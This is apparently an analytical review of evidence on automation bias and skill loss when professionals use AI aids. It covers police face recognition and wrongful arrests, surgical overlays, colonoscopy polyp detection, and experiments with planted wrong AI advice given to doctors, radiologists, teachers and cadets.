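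The labels had the same influence whether volunteers thought they came from a computer or a person. This suggests the effect is closer to anchoring than to special deference to machines, so a second officer who knows the first officer's verdict may be no more independent than one who knows the software's.

Face recognition software influences people more when the faces are harder to compare. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found a larger effect when the faces were masked. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people also relied more on the software when they had to hurry. Officers on the street often have to judge a partly hidden face quickly.

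Face recognition software can still make people more accurate. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people compared faces more accurately when they saw labels derived from a real face recognition system. But they were less accurate than the system alone, so they must have overruled it when it was right more often than they corrected its errors. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that software helped people notice the rare cases in which two photographs showed different people, a task similar to passport control, but could also bias them. The same person comparing faces can therefore accept bad advice too often while also rejecting too much good advice.

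### Live alerts on British streets

In live facial recognition, cameras scan a crowd and officers decide whether to act on each alert. Fussey, Davies and Innes, in *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion* (2021), studied the two major British police trials, in London and South Wales. They argue that officers' discretion affects what the technology does in practice, and that the technology also affects how officers use that discretion. Computer Weekly's account of their work explains that an officer who recognises someone may have grounds to stop and search that person, but with live facial recognition the system recognises the person before the officer does.

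In 2019, Fussey and Daragh Murray published figures from six of the London deployments. Operators dismissed 16 of the 42 alerts as not credible. Officers pursued the people flagged by the other 26, lost four in the crowd and stopped 22. Identity checks showed that the software had correctly identified eight of those stopped and misidentified 14.

The operators rejected more than a third of the alerts. But if all 16 rejected alerts were false, which nobody verified, the operators still let through 14 of 30 false alerts. Their review of the two pictures left many errors for the identity check on the street to catch. This does not show that they deferred too much, because a brief identity check can be a reasonable response to a match that is probably wrong.

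Officers in those trials also had good reason to doubt the software. Metropolitan Police officers now have much less reason to expect an error, since the force's more recent figures show 10 false alerts and 962 arrests in a year. Having fewer false alerts is safer overall, but an officer who almost never sees one may examine the next less carefully.

### Arrests after a false match

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. Face recognition software had matched a blurry image from the shop's security video to his old driving licence photograph. Detectives then put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him out. The contractor had seen the theft only on the same video. The police had not established where Williams was at the time of the theft.

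Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for robbery and carjacking in February 2023 after another false match. The victim had picked an old photograph of Woodruff from a line-up. Officers arrested her even though she was eight months pregnant and the woman in the security video was not visibly pregnant.

In both cases, the police wrongly treated the line-up as independent confirmation. The software had selected an innocent person because they looked like the suspect, so a witness was likely to see the same resemblance. An alibi, a phone record or a visible pregnancy would have been a better check because none of these depends on a person's face. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police agreed not to hold a line-up based on a face match alone.

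These cases show that human review, the formal safeguard, can fail at several steps in a row. How often it fails is unknown, because nobody has a full count of the searches, the false matches or the errors that detectives caught. How much the software contributed is also unclear, since detectives have relied on weak identifications since line-ups began.

### Glasses on patrol

Police glasses with facial recognition could cause these problems when an officer meets someone in person. The officer would have less time to compare faces than an investigator at a desk, but could speak to the person and ask for identification. Studies with police officers have so far mostly measured whether they like the idea of using the glasses.

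In the summer of 2020, 75 Dutch street and mounted officers tried augmented reality glasses in a field experiment. *The potential of Augmented Reality Glasses in the Practice of Street Policing* (Hoevers, 2021) reports that both groups were enthusiastic. Mounted officers thought the glasses would be particularly useful because their work takes them all over the country. SiliconANGLE's *Vuzix Corp. brings augmented reality to Netherlands National Police investigations* (2020), which probably describes the same trial, says the glasses gave officers information about unfamiliar areas.

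Hoevers found that officers' acceptance depended mainly on the risks they saw and what they thought others expected of them, rather than on stress. The experiment measured acceptance, so it does not show whether the glasses improved anyone's decisions.

Brännström, García Laredo and colleagues, in *Trustworthy AI and Mixed Reality in Police Interventions* (2026), asked 39 police instructors in Catalonia and Sweden to wear headsets in an exercise where they stopped a car with a wanted suspect inside. The researchers kept the headsets switched off so that the instructors could experience wearing one without it changing the exercise. Afterwards, the instructors generally expected an AI system in such a headset to be useful, though none of them had used one.

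Police in China and India have used face recognition glasses in public. Railway police in Zhengzhou began wearing them in 2018, and Chinese state media soon credited them with the capture of seven wanted people and 26 people travelling under false identities. Delhi's police announced glasses for the 2026 Republic Day parade. These counts do not show how many innocent people officers stopped, or what they would have done without the glasses.

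The European Union funded a more ambitious system called DARLENE, which connects an officer's glasses to street cameras and other sensors. According to CORDIS's *AI glasses to support fight against crime*, police officers tried it in two simulations, one with suspicious objects and injured people at an airport and one with armed attackers in a crowded place. The article reports that officers were "more efficient and precise" with the glasses but gives no figures.

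A separate DARLENE test did produce results. Twenty officers watched videos of staged terrorist attacks with and without the system's graphics, which highlight people and objects. Before some videos they did mental arithmetic to raise their stress, and before others they watched something relaxing. The table shows how many questions about the scene they answered correctly and how aware of the situation they felt, with higher scores meaning more aware.

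| Condition | Correct answers without graphics | Correct answers with graphics | Felt awareness without graphics | Felt awareness with graphics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 62% | 71% | 18.2 | 21.0 |
| Stressed | 67% | 70% | 17.9 | 23.6 |

Stressed officers answered only about three percentage points more of the questions correctly with the graphics, which could easily be due to chance in a group of 20. Argo and colleagues nevertheless cite this test as evidence that such graphics improve awareness under stress. The graphics did make stressed officers feel much more aware, with an increase twice as large as when they were relaxed. If this pattern is real, the graphics raise officers' confidence more under stress than when they are relaxed, but improve their knowledge less. The test also did not compare correct graphics with incorrect ones, so it doesn't show whether officers would notice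 a mistake.

Argo and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on displays for emergency crews. Of these, 45 involved law enforcement, and many of these only proposed a design or described a prototype. A search found no trial that measured the quality of officers' decisions when they wore glasses with such displays, so it is unknown whether they would follow false alerts, reject correct ones or respond sensibly to both.

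Researchers could test how warnings affect officers in exercises that police schools already run. In the vehicle stop that Brännström and colleagues used, an actor was ordered out of a car at a distance and tried to hide a knife under it while the officers decided whether to stay behind cover or move in. With the headsets switched on, researchers could give some officers a correct warning about a weapon, some a false one and some none. Instructors who knew where the knife was could score what each officer noticed and did.

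## AI overlays during operations and colonoscopy, and dependence on them

AI overlays for surgeons are more developed than those for police officers. Researchers have measured how the surgical overlays change surgeons' decisions, though mostly with recorded video. Cosma and colleagues examined 39 reports on software that recognises anatomy or judges safety in gallbladder surgery. In 24 of them, the software had been tested only on its developers' own pictures and videos.

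### How the software draws an overlay

An overlay starts with a frame, a single still picture from the endoscope's video. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Assistance for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in a working operating theatre that sent a second copy of the video to a computer, which ran several models at about 60 frames a second and drew the results on a separate screen. If smoke, blood or an instrument covers a duct, or the surgeon has not yet exposed it, the model can only estimate where it is from what surrounds it.

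A segmentation model assigns each pixel to a category, such as duct, gallbladder or safe zone. It may perform badly in a new hospital even if it did very well in testing. Cosma and colleagues describe a model that scored 0.96 out of 1 for overlap with the correct outlines, but missed much of the anatomy in pictures from another source. Its developers had split their pictures at random into training and test sets. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so a random split can fill the test set with near-copies of the training pictures.

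The software then applies a threshold, as in face recognition, to turn the model's output into a coloured zone or a box. One detector found the main bile duct in 465 of the 468 short clips that contained it, but also reported it in 25 of the 31 that did not. Its accuracy was still 94% because nearly all the clips contained the duct.

The overlay also appears slightly late. One landmark detector took 0.18 seconds to process each image. If a surgeon pulls tissue aside at two centimetres a second, an outline with that delay trails the tissue by 3.6 millimetres, roughly the width of the small duct the surgeon intends to cut. Cosma and colleagues found that developers were inconsistent in reporting delays and how well their systems recovered after something blocked the view.

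### Safe zones and the critical view of safety

GoNoGoNet, the Go/No-Go model that Madani's group built, colours safe areas green and unsafe areas red. Researchers compare its zones with those that experts draw, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × shared area / (experts' area + model's area)

In the developers' own tests, GoNoGoNet scored 0.70 for safe zones and 0.83 for unsafe ones, on a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 is a perfect match. In a later test on outside data, it scored 0.58 and 0.80, and coloured green only 52% of the area that experts considered safe. If these averages describe the same pixels, about a third of the green area lay outside the experts' safe zone. The model still classified 92% of pixels correctly, probably because so much of each picture is background. Failing to mark a safe area may slow a surgeon down, but marking dangerous tissue green could lead the surgeon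 to cut it.

Khalid, Laplante and colleagues (2023), in *Use of artificial intelligence for decision-support to avoid high-risk behaviors*, describe GoNoGoNet as a potential way to prevent bile duct injuries. Cosma and colleagues describe a test on old videos of 11 operations with such an injury and 11 without. Surgeons used their instruments outside the green zone more often in the operations with an injury. But the actions that caused the injuries were spread across green, red and unmarked areas, so staying in the green zone would not have prevented every injury.

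DeepCVS assesses whether the surgeon has reached the critical view of safety, which surgeons should have before they cut anything. To reach it, the surgeon must clear fat and fibrous tissue from the area between the gallbladder, the liver and the ducts, free the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, and see only two structures entering the gallbladder. DeepCVS first outlines the anatomy and then judges whether each of these three conditions is met. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy when a condition was met and its accuracy when one was not, was 71%, compared with 50% for guessing.

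Newer models seem better, but their scores are hard to interpret. In a 2024 contest run by SAGES, an American society of endoscopic surgeons, the winning model's ratings matched those of experts about 96% of the time. But in one set of 431 operation videos that Cosma and colleagues describe, surgeons had achieved the full view in only 4.3%, so a program that labelled every video "not achieved" would have been correct on about 96% of them. Another model, tested during 40 live operations, matched the surgeons' reports in 33 of the 34 operations where they said they had achieved the view and in all six where they said they had not. Six cases are too few to show that the model rarely classifies an incomplete view as complete, which is the more dangerous mistake.

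### The Toronto trial

A randomised trial in Toronto (NCT07186803) is testing GoNoGoNet and DeepCVS together in live operations. University Health Network's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* lists a planned enrolment of ten surgeons or surgical fellows and 50 patients, although the registry lists a target of 70 participants in total. The researchers randomly assign each surgeon to operate with or without AI. Surgeons in the AI group can look at a monitor that shows either GoNoGoNet's zones or DeepCVS's written feedback, and can ask to switch between them or turn them off.

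The main outcome is the share of operations in which the surgeon fully achieves the critical view. Experts judge this from videos without knowing which surgeons had AI. The record reproduced by Syfrah (2025), a site that lists clinical trials, also includes whether surgeons dissect above a "line of safety", reports from surgeons and observers, and data from patients' charts up to 30 days after the operation. The record was last updated in January 2026, when the trial was still recruiting and was due to finish on 30 July. A search found no later status or results.

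The trial has about 25 patients in each group, and some surgeons are better than others, so it is likely to detect only a very large improvement, such as from 40% to 80% of operations. It can't show whether AI prevents major bile duct injuries, because even at the higher published rate of 0.36%, 50 operations would produce an average of 0.18 injuries.

DeepCVS also gives surgeons feedback on the same three conditions that the experts use to judge them. If the AI group does better, it may be because the surgeons were reminded to meet all three, rather than because the models identified the anatomy well. IHU Strasbourg's *Smart Intraoperative Reminder to Implement Safety Principles in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* describes a separate trial, also recruiting, of a reminder during surgery. The Toronto surgeons will presumably see some wrong guidance, since both models make mistakes, but none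 of the registered outcomes separates their responses to right and wrong guidance.

### Experiments with recorded operations

Mascagni and colleagues avoided the risk of wrong guidance in their three live operations by hiding the models' output from the surgeons. The equipment never malfunctioned, but three operations are weak evidence of reliability. A system that failed in a third of operations would still have about a 30% chance of completing three without a fault.

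The benefits look large in tests on recorded video. Sonoda and colleagues randomly assigned ten surgeons, all in their fifth or sixth year after graduation, to answer 20 safety questions with or without their alert-zone overlay. Surgeons chose a safe place to cut 58% of the time without the overlay and 90% with it. They recognised the outline of the gallbladder's surface 70% of the time without it and 92% with it.

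With so few surgeons, a difference in ability between the groups could account for part of the gap. The overlay may also have nearly given away the answers, because it marks the area that surgeons should avoid under the guideline. Sonoda and colleagues' summary gives no separate result for pictures on which the overlay was wrong. Some of its boundaries must have been off, because the overlap between the overlay and the experts' alert zone was only about 70% of the total area the two covered.

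Cosma and colleagues describe another video experiment, which provides a little more evidence about bad guidance. Overlays of the anatomy changed 26.9% of surgeons' answers, and reviewers judged 70% of those changes to be safer. The overlays therefore made about 19% of all answers safer and changed another 8% without making them safer. Some of the changes in that second group may have been harmless, so 8% is an upper limit on the share of answers that the overlays made worse.

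*AI Enhanced Surgeons' Faster Responses To Intraoperative Bleeding In Laparoscopic Surgery* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger randomised trial, also outside the operating theatre. In the trial, 77 surgeons watched 20 video clips and clicked on each bleeding point as soon as they saw it. For 38 of them, an AI model drew a box around any bleeding it detected. These surgeons took about 2.3 seconds to click on the right spot, compared with 3.1 seconds for the others. They also found more bleeding points (18 against 15), needed fewer clicks and reported less negative emotion.

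In the same group's earlier analysis of 634 operations, surgeons took from less than a second to more than a minute to gain initial control of bleeding. Saving 0.8 seconds is small compared with that range, though finding three more bleeding points could matter more. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that clicking on a screen also leaves out most of the surgeon's work, which includes reaching the vessel and stopping the bleeding.

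In its own test, the model missed 12% of clips with bleeding, and 16% of its alerts were false. Zhang and colleagues do not report how surgeons did when the box was missing or in the wrong place. A wrong click in the experiment wasted a fraction of a second, but pressing on the wrong spot in an operation lets the bleeding continue.

None of these experiments can therefore measure the rate of over-reliance. To measure it, researchers would have to deliberately put wrong zones in the overlay, as experiments on image reading have done with AI advice, and also leave some dangerous structures unmarked.

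### AI boxes in colonoscopy

There is much more evidence from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software analyzes the video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. Polyps include adenomas and less dangerous growths. Researchers usually measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

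A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised this rate by 8.1 percentage points, according to Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Most of the extra polyps found are very small. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that doctors using AI also removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, a kind that seldom becomes cancer, and that each examination took only nine seconds longer.

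Results in other settings have varied. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. It compared 42 randomly selected sites that received AI with 97 that did not, and detection improved among doctors at every skill level. But a randomised trial with 914 patients in German private practices found no significant gain, according to ReachMD. A trial at expert centres for patients with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer, also found no significant gain, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds*.

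It is less certain that the extra finds prevent cancer. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 2026 conference study in which 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer six to 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before. This is encouraging, but the study compared different periods, so other improvements in care could explain some of the difference.

In a survey of 124 doctors in the veterans' study, nearly 78% liked using the software, but half thought it gave too many false alerts and a quarter worried about relying on it too much, according to AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

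### Where doctors look when the software is on

Troya and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, tracked the eyes of 21 people with varying experience of colonoscopy. Each person watched 29 video clips twice, once with boxes drawn by the AI and once without. The software detected polyps after a median of 1.16 seconds. People took 2.97 seconds alone and 2.90 seconds with the boxes, so the software's speed barely made them faster.

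They may have spent the extra time checking the boxes. If so, the checks were imperfect, because they mistook normal tissue for polyps more often when the software was on. This would happen if they accepted some false boxes, but the published summary does not show that the tissue they misjudged had a box around it.

Their eyes also travelled a shorter distance with the software on. The doctors may have been searching more efficiently, or waiting for the software to draw a box instead of searching. A wider search can help. In a randomised trial described in AGA's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, doctors found adenomas in 53.3% of patients when a system encouraged them to look at the edges of the screen, compared with 39.2% without it. That trial did not test whether AI boxes make doctors neglect the edges. Syfrah lists a completed trial of how AI affects doctors'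 gaze during live colonoscopies, but a search found no results from it.

### How dependence differs from automation bias

Dependence is a fall in unaided performance after a period of using an aid, whereas automation bias causes errors while the aid is in use. Suppose a doctor found adenomas in 28% of patients before using AI, and now finds them in 34% with it and 22% without it. The doctor has become dependent, even though the software helps when it is running. Another doctor might often accept the software's false detections but search as well as ever without it, which would be automation bias without dependence.

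A fall in unaided performance may reflect lost skill or less effort. A doctor who has forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like needs retraining, but one who has got used to searching less carefully because the software usually catches what they miss might recover within days of switching it off.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study by Budzyń and colleagues, propose a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps can pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. If they are right, doctors should have improved at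 these other tasks as their unaided detection fell, and researchers could measure that.

Surgeons have had little opportunity to become dependent on AI. *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?* (Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 surgeons on five continents and found that 79% had never used AI tools during an operation, but about 76% said they would be confident relying on clinically validated ones. They rated recognition of anatomy as the most useful function and guidance on decisions as among the least useful, so they seem to want cues more than recommendations.

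### The fall in unaided detection in Poland

Budzyń and colleagues looked for dependence on AI at four Polish centres that introduced it in late 2021. The software switched on or off automatically by date, so doctors used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared roughly three months before AI with three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the system in place. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

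| Period | AI during the colonoscopy | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. Some press summaries wrongly said the fall occurred in colonoscopies with AI. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and for differences between doctors. The proportion of male patients had also risen, which should have increased detection because men have more adenomas.

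The most serious objection is that the doctors' work changed during the study. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that busier or more tired doctors might have found less. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture, especially since the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

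The results of colonoscopies done with AI strengthen this objection. If AI had added eight percentage points to an unchanged baseline, the detection rate with AI would have been about 36%, but it was 25.3%, lower than before AI was introduced. Something that affected all colonoscopies, such as a heavier workload or different patients, would explain why detection was low both with and without AI. Dependence could also explain this, but only if the software made up for just part of the skill the doctors had lost.

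About two-thirds of the fall in detections also came from the five female doctors, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate among the 14 male doctors fell by 2.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The five women had started with a high rate, and the two centres with the highest starting rates also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

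The finding may also concern less important growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found about the same number of advanced adenomas per procedure before and after AI was introduced, and detected six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a harmful change. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Replying to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues described it as generating hypotheses rather than reaching definitive conclusions.

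If the effect is real, trials may also have overstated the benefit of AI. Doctors in those trials often worked both with and without the software, so dependence may have lowered the results in the group without AI. Suppose AI raises the adenoma detection rate by eight percentage points when it is on, and dependence lowers the rate by six when it is off. A hospital would then detect adenomas in more patients than before it adopted AI if it used AI in more than 43% of colonoscopies. But if the eight-point gain is measured from a baseline that dependence has already lowered by six, the true gain is only two points, and the hospital would need to use AI in more than 75%.

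### Later studies found no lasting loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Before the study, seven had performed 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies and the other six had done more. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of five millimetres or larger.

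| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's performance differed significantly between the periods before and after AI use. For the more experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall of up to about five percentage points or a rise of up to about two. This makes a loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, but a smaller loss would fit both studies.

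The studies also differ in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that dependence may fade once the software is gone, which would fit a change in effort better than a loss of skill. Their study is less informative about the less experienced doctors. These doctors were still learning, and their colonoscopies before and after AI were about 17 months apart on average, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some dependence. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

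A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues is closer to the Polish one, because only half of the examination rooms had AI. It covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who already had high detection rates continued to improve in colonoscopies without AI, and those with low rates showed no significant change. This is evidence against a large and lasting loss of skill, although three years of practice could have offset a small one.

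To separate dependence from learning and from changes in patients, researchers would need to randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months and others to work without it, then test both groups without it. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% would take more than 800 unaided colonoscopies in each group, and more still to allow for differences between doctors. Repeating the test a few weeks after the doctors stopped using AI would help show whether they had lost a skill or only a habit.

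## Deference to AI advice: experiments with doctors, officer cadets and other experts

In fields other than surgery, researchers have deliberately given professionals incorrect AI advice and measured how much of the error carried over into their final decisions. Some of the error carried over in every experiment, but the amount varied widely. Other experiments found that experts made too little use of advice that was better than their own judgement.

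### Doctors and planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan. Each doctor had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a version in which the researchers had put errors into three of the six.

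Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which recommendations each doctor had received. Doctors given sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (plausible range 8 to 20). The doctor's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% of cases with flawed ones.

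These averages cover all six cases, but in three of them every doctor was given sound recommendations. If the errors affected only the other three, the doctors' first choice was still right in about 62% of those. Some doctors presumably spotted the errors, and others may never have looked at the recommendation, since consulting it was voluntary.

The trial doesn't show how much harm the errors did, because every doctor in it had access to AI advice. Sound recommendations may have helped doctors reach 90.5%. If they would have scored 75% alone, the errors lowered their scores by about 13 points on the flawed cases, and the rest of the 29-point gap came from not receiving sound advice. Separating these effects would require adding a group without AI, such as the one in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). A follow-up trial with 72 doctors,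 *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also gave everyone AI advice and found that cues about its reliability raised scores by 7.6 points.

The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) has the same gap. The 27 radiologists rated images on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, and believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. Of the last 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating, as reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

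| Radiologists | With a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These effects are among the largest in the field, but the radiologists did not copy every suggestion. If they had, they would have scored 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. Even the inexperienced radiologists rejected about a fifth of the right suggestions. Right suggestions brought all three groups to about the same level, so any difference in skill is not visible in the first column. The very experienced radiologists may have done better with wrong suggestions because they were more sceptical, or because they were better at reading mammograms.

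A smaller experiment did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries on 20 scans, once with AI marks and once without. When the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and 7 of 30 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

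Because the same people read the same scans both ways, this is better evidence that the false marks changed readers' minds. The evidence that long experience gives complete protection is weaker, since each group probably had only three readers. The readers also used a graded scale, so some who stopped calling a scan unremarkable may have become only slightly suspicious, which is a reasonable response to a mark from a system that is usually right.

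### How far pathologists move toward an estimate

When the answer is a number, people can also move part of the way toward the advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Stuck on Suggestions*, the experiment on tumour cells described earlier. The 28 experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience, judged the 20 tissue images alone at least two weeks before they saw the AI system's estimates. The system was a real one that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

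The advice reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown. But the experts also gave up 38 right judgements after seeing wrong predictions. A judgement counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing.

The reported rate of 7% is a share of all 560 aided estimates, so it does not show how often the experts deferred to a wrong prediction. If the system was on the wrong side of the 25% line for four of the 20 images, for example, the experts would have seen 112 wrong predictions, and the 38 harmful changes would be 34% of them. The overall rate depends on how often the system is wrong as well as on how often experts defer to it, so it can be low even when they defer often.

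To measure partial movement, the researchers fitted a weighted average to all the estimates:

final estimate = 0.55 × expert's own earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate + a constant

They interpret the weight of 0.44 as anchoring. But they also say that people usually move about 30% of the way toward advice, and that moving halfway would generally be rational if the adviser is independent and well-intentioned. A weight of 0.44 is therefore not a mistake in itself. Experts still moved toward the AI when its estimate was worse than their own, although they moved less, and this is a stronger sign of a problem.

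The 0.44 may also overstate the AI's influence. An expert who misjudges an image one day may judge it better two weeks later without any help. If the AI's estimate is also good, the expert will seem to have moved toward it, even if they never looked at the estimate. Some of the 38 harmful changes and some of the 29 helpful ones might likewise have happened without the AI, and a second round without it would have shown how many.

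### Whether it matters that the advice comes from an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether people treat the same error differently when they think a machine made it. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked correct or incorrect, and a score of 5 out of 10 that was always wrong by three points. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair score was 8 and the 5 was harsh. Others saw one correct answer, so the fair score was 2 and the 5 was lenient. The researchers randomly told teachers that the score came from a colleague or an AI system, then asked what score the work deserved.

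The table shows how far the teachers' scores were from the fair score, on average.

| Suggested score | Said to come from a colleague | Said to come from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh (5 when 8 was fair) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Lenient (5 when 2 was fair) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the score was harsh, the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points (plausible range 0.10 to 0.50) after adjustment for differences between the teachers, making it 22% larger than with a colleague's score. When the score was lenient, the label made no significant difference.

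A teacher who kept the suggested 5 would have been three points out. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh score were 1.4 points out on average, so most of the error with the AI label would probably have occurred without that label. No group graded the exercise without a suggested score, so it's also unclear how much of the error came from the suggestion. Some teachers may have disagreed with the researchers about the fair score.

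Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let harsh AI scores stand because they thought the AI was more competent. But they also report that teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both the harsh and the lenient case, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a score, so they may partly have been justifying their choice. The experiment is good evidence that the direction of an error can matter, but it does not establish why.

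### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Officers will often have less time to decide than teachers do. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a timed military task with clearly right or wrong answers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with the 702 members of the original sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

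Each participant classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. After they answered, they usually received an identification from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The message described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested. The researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so about half of it was wrong however the adviser was described.

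For the five easier aircraft, participants could check the advice against a guide. Cadets switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 3.9% of these trials (20 of 516), and the public did so in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). But these totals appear to include every easy trial with AI advice, and the advice was right in about half of them. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets (plausible range 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%).

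Even these rates include people whose first answer was already wrong. In practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If their first answers in the easy trials were about as accurate, cadets abandoned a right answer in roughly 11% of cases where wrong advice contradicted it, and the public in roughly 35%. The practice rounds had no time limit, so these estimates are rough.

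### Cadets who already agreed with the advice

Kahn and colleagues also report "algorithm aversion", which they define as rejecting correct advice, in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's. They conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, and that the cadets were no better than the public in this respect.

The counts do not support either conclusion. About 258 of the cadets' 516 trials had correct advice, and the paper classes 229 trials as aversion. If all 229 were rejections of correct advice, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in almost nine out of ten trials with such advice. At the accuracy they showed during practice, they would have been wrong in only about 60. In the other 170 or so, the cadets must have already given the answer the AI recommended and had no reason to change it. By the same calculation,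 members of the public already agreed with the AI in nearly half of their 718 cases. The experiment therefore does not show how often either group rejected correct advice that could have fixed a mistake.

The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often is more secure, but its cause is uncertain. Members of the public scored 52% during practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, so many of them may not have learned the task or may not have been trying. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The cadets may have resisted wrong advice because they could recognise the aircraft, rather than because they understood AI better.

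The statistical model adjusts for practice accuracy, which had no significant effect. Skill could still matter, because the effects of low skill could offset each other. A less skilled person is probably easier to persuade, but also starts with fewer right answers that wrong advice could change.

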